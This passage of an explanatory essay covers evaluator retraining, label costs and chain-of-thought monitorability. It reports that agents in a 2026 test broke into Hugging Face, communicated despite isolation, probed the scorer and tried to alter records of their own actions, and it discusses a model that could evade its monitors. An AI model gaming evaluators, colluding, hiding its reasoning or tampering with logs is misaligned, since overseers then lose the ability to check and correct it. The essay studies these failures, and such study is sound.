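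Repeating the analysis also produces more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting an imaginary fault, 64 analyses have a 96% chance of reporting at least one. The second step is needed to catch these, and it works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues also used such checks to stop the evaluator from earning full reward when it gave the right score for invented reasons.

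In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced human ones, and quality checks showed that they agreed well with experts' judgements. Human experts also marked the final system's best proofs, and their marks showed that the policy had really improved, not just raised its scores from the evaluator. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

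This is closer to an evaluating side with no outside help than most of the retraining experiments are. In the last two rounds, the label source was no larger than the policy and had no reference solutions, although it had been trained on the experts' earlier labels. Its advantage came mostly from extra computation per judgement.

Extra computation doesn't help when every analysis misses the same fault. The proof gets full marks, and retraining then teaches the evaluator that such proofs are correct. Discarding the unclear proofs may also remove the cases the evaluator could have learned most from. Proofs are also a favourable setting, since a reader can in principle check every step, whereas sixty-four readings of a business plan might all miss that its market doesn't exist.

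### How often can developers update the evaluator?

Even a good correction can come too late if the policy trains for a long time before the evaluator changes. The interval between evaluator updates was 6,000 policy updates in the loop Wolf and colleagues ran and one in *Cooper*. As a rough model, suppose the exploitation gap widens at a constant rate during training and each retraining closes it. The largest gap is then the rate multiplied by the interval, so a policy that finds exploits twice as fast needs corrections twice as often to keep the largest gap the same.

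People may not be able to supply labels at that rate. Suppose a run has 6,000 policy updates, the developers retrain the evaluator every 200 updates, and each retraining needs 1,000 new labels, for a total of 30,000. If each label takes a minute, people can produce them in 500 hours. If the outputs are long research reports that take an hour each to check, the labels take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Retraining twice as often would double the hours in both cases.

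Developers can reduce this burden in several ways. They can label only the outputs on which evaluators disagree, though this misses errors that the evaluators share. They can use automated labels, as Shao and colleagues did, and leave the unclear cases to people. They can also pause the policy's training until the labels are ready. The evaluator then has to keep up with the policy in training steps but not in hours. A slow label source would still delay development, and developers may not accept that delay.

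The content of the labels also affects how quickly an evaluator stops rewarding an exploit. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then trained them on sentences that gave a different answer. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. None of the new sentences said the old answer was wrong. An evaluator trained only on examples of good outputs might likewise keep rewarding the same exploits. Labels that mark one output as worse than another avoid this problem, because they show the evaluator what to reject as well as what to accept.

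### Reports from the frontier in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

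Unintended faults in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Like the chatbot that can't compare decimals, these agents had no honest way to raise their scores, and greater capability wouldn't have helped.

The agents also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. This belief didn't deter them, and they put a great deal of effort into finding ways around the check, including ways to alter the records of their own actions. In the repeated games discussed earlier, uncertainty about the evaluator protected it. The policies in those games couldn't investigate the evaluator outside the game, but a capable agent with access to other systems may be able to.

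By cooperating, the agents achieved things that METR thinks none of them could have managed alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Ratings like those Engels and colleagues used describe one model at a time, so they could underestimate a large group of copies that can communicate.

The investigation also shows how hard it can be for people to supply the labels. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 of computing credits. Because this was a test rather than a training run, it doesn't show whether retraining the scorer would have stopped the behaviour.

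An evaluator can also lose information when developers upgrade the policy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can do this compared with previous models. A monitor that was adequate for the previous model may therefore need more skill, or another source of information, to stay as effective.

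In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. The policy's measured behaviour improved while the evaluator became less able to observe it. To the extent that the measurements rely on reading the model's reasoning, this loss makes the improvement less certain.

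Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.
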